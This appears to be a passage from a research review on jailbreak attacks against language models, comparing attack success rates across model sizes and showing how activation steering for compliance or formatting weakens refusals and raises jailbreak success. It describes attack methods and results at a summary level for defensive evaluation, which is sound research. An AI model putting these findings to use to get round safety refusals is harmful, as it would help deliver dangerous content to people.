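The activation-guided attack was run on a single model, Llama-2-7B, for 200 steps. Its best version succeeded on 91% of requests, counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. But the same count gave 39% with no attack, and the HarmBench judge classified only 1% of the attacked answers as harmful. The attack evidently removed refusal phrases far more often than it obtained harmful content, even from a fairly small model.

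The comparison across model sizes used a different attack, which targets the model's output. With 500 steps, it succeeded on 58% of requests with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 34% with the 4-billion and 0% with the 12-billion. A response again counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. This measure tends to overstate success, so the 0% is a real failure of the attack. Cakar and colleagues did not run this attack on the 27-billion-parameter model.

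Other studies suggest that model size helps less reliably. In *JailBound* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was more vulnerable than both the smaller and the larger versions tested, and the most vulnerable model in each of two Qwen series was also mid-sized. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models, but the correlation across seven models was not statistically significant (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12).

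*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the compute an attacker needs, which may explain some of the disagreement. Larger Qwen2.5 models took up to 20 times as much compute to break with GCG but only 2.8 times as much with a type of attack that uses less compute, and success rates stayed similar across sizes. A larger model can therefore have a 0% attack success rate at one compute budget and be as breakable as a smaller model at a higher budget. Requiring more compute from attackers is a practical benefit, but it isn't the same as a larger certified radius.

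### A margin belongs to one version of a model

Developers also use steering for harmless purposes, such as making a model more helpful or making it answer in a fixed format. For a linear head applied to the steered layer, adding a steering vector v to every activation changes a harmful prompt's margin by the component of v along the head's direction. If the margin is 4 and v has length 6 and a cosine of −0.5 with that direction, the margin falls to 1.

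Benign activations move by the same amount, so the defender can restore the margin by lowering the threshold by 3. But the model's own refusal has no threshold the developer can adjust, and in later layers the shift may affect harmful and benign prompts differently.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) computed one steering vector from 100 harmless instructions to make Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B more compliant, and another to make them answer in JSON, a structured data format. Steering moved the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. Against the steered models, attackers who could only submit text succeeded on more than 80% of the 400 HarmBench requests, and in some cases on nearly 99%. Steering sometimes brought little benefit. For Llama-3-8B, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 0%.

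Steering meant to make a model safer can also weaken its refusals. When Azizi and colleagues used a standard steering method to strengthen refusal, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests dropped from 78% to between 36% and 44%. After they removed the sharp part of the steering vector, the rate rose to between 88% and 98%.

Checking that a steered model still refuses harmful requests can miss such damage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods intended to reduce unnecessary refusals, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models largely kept refusing plain harmful requests but became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even when the method explicitly preserved refusal. After any change to the model, the defender therefore has to repeat the attacks rather than only remeasure the margin on plain requests, and has to recompute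 any certificate that depends on the modified layers.
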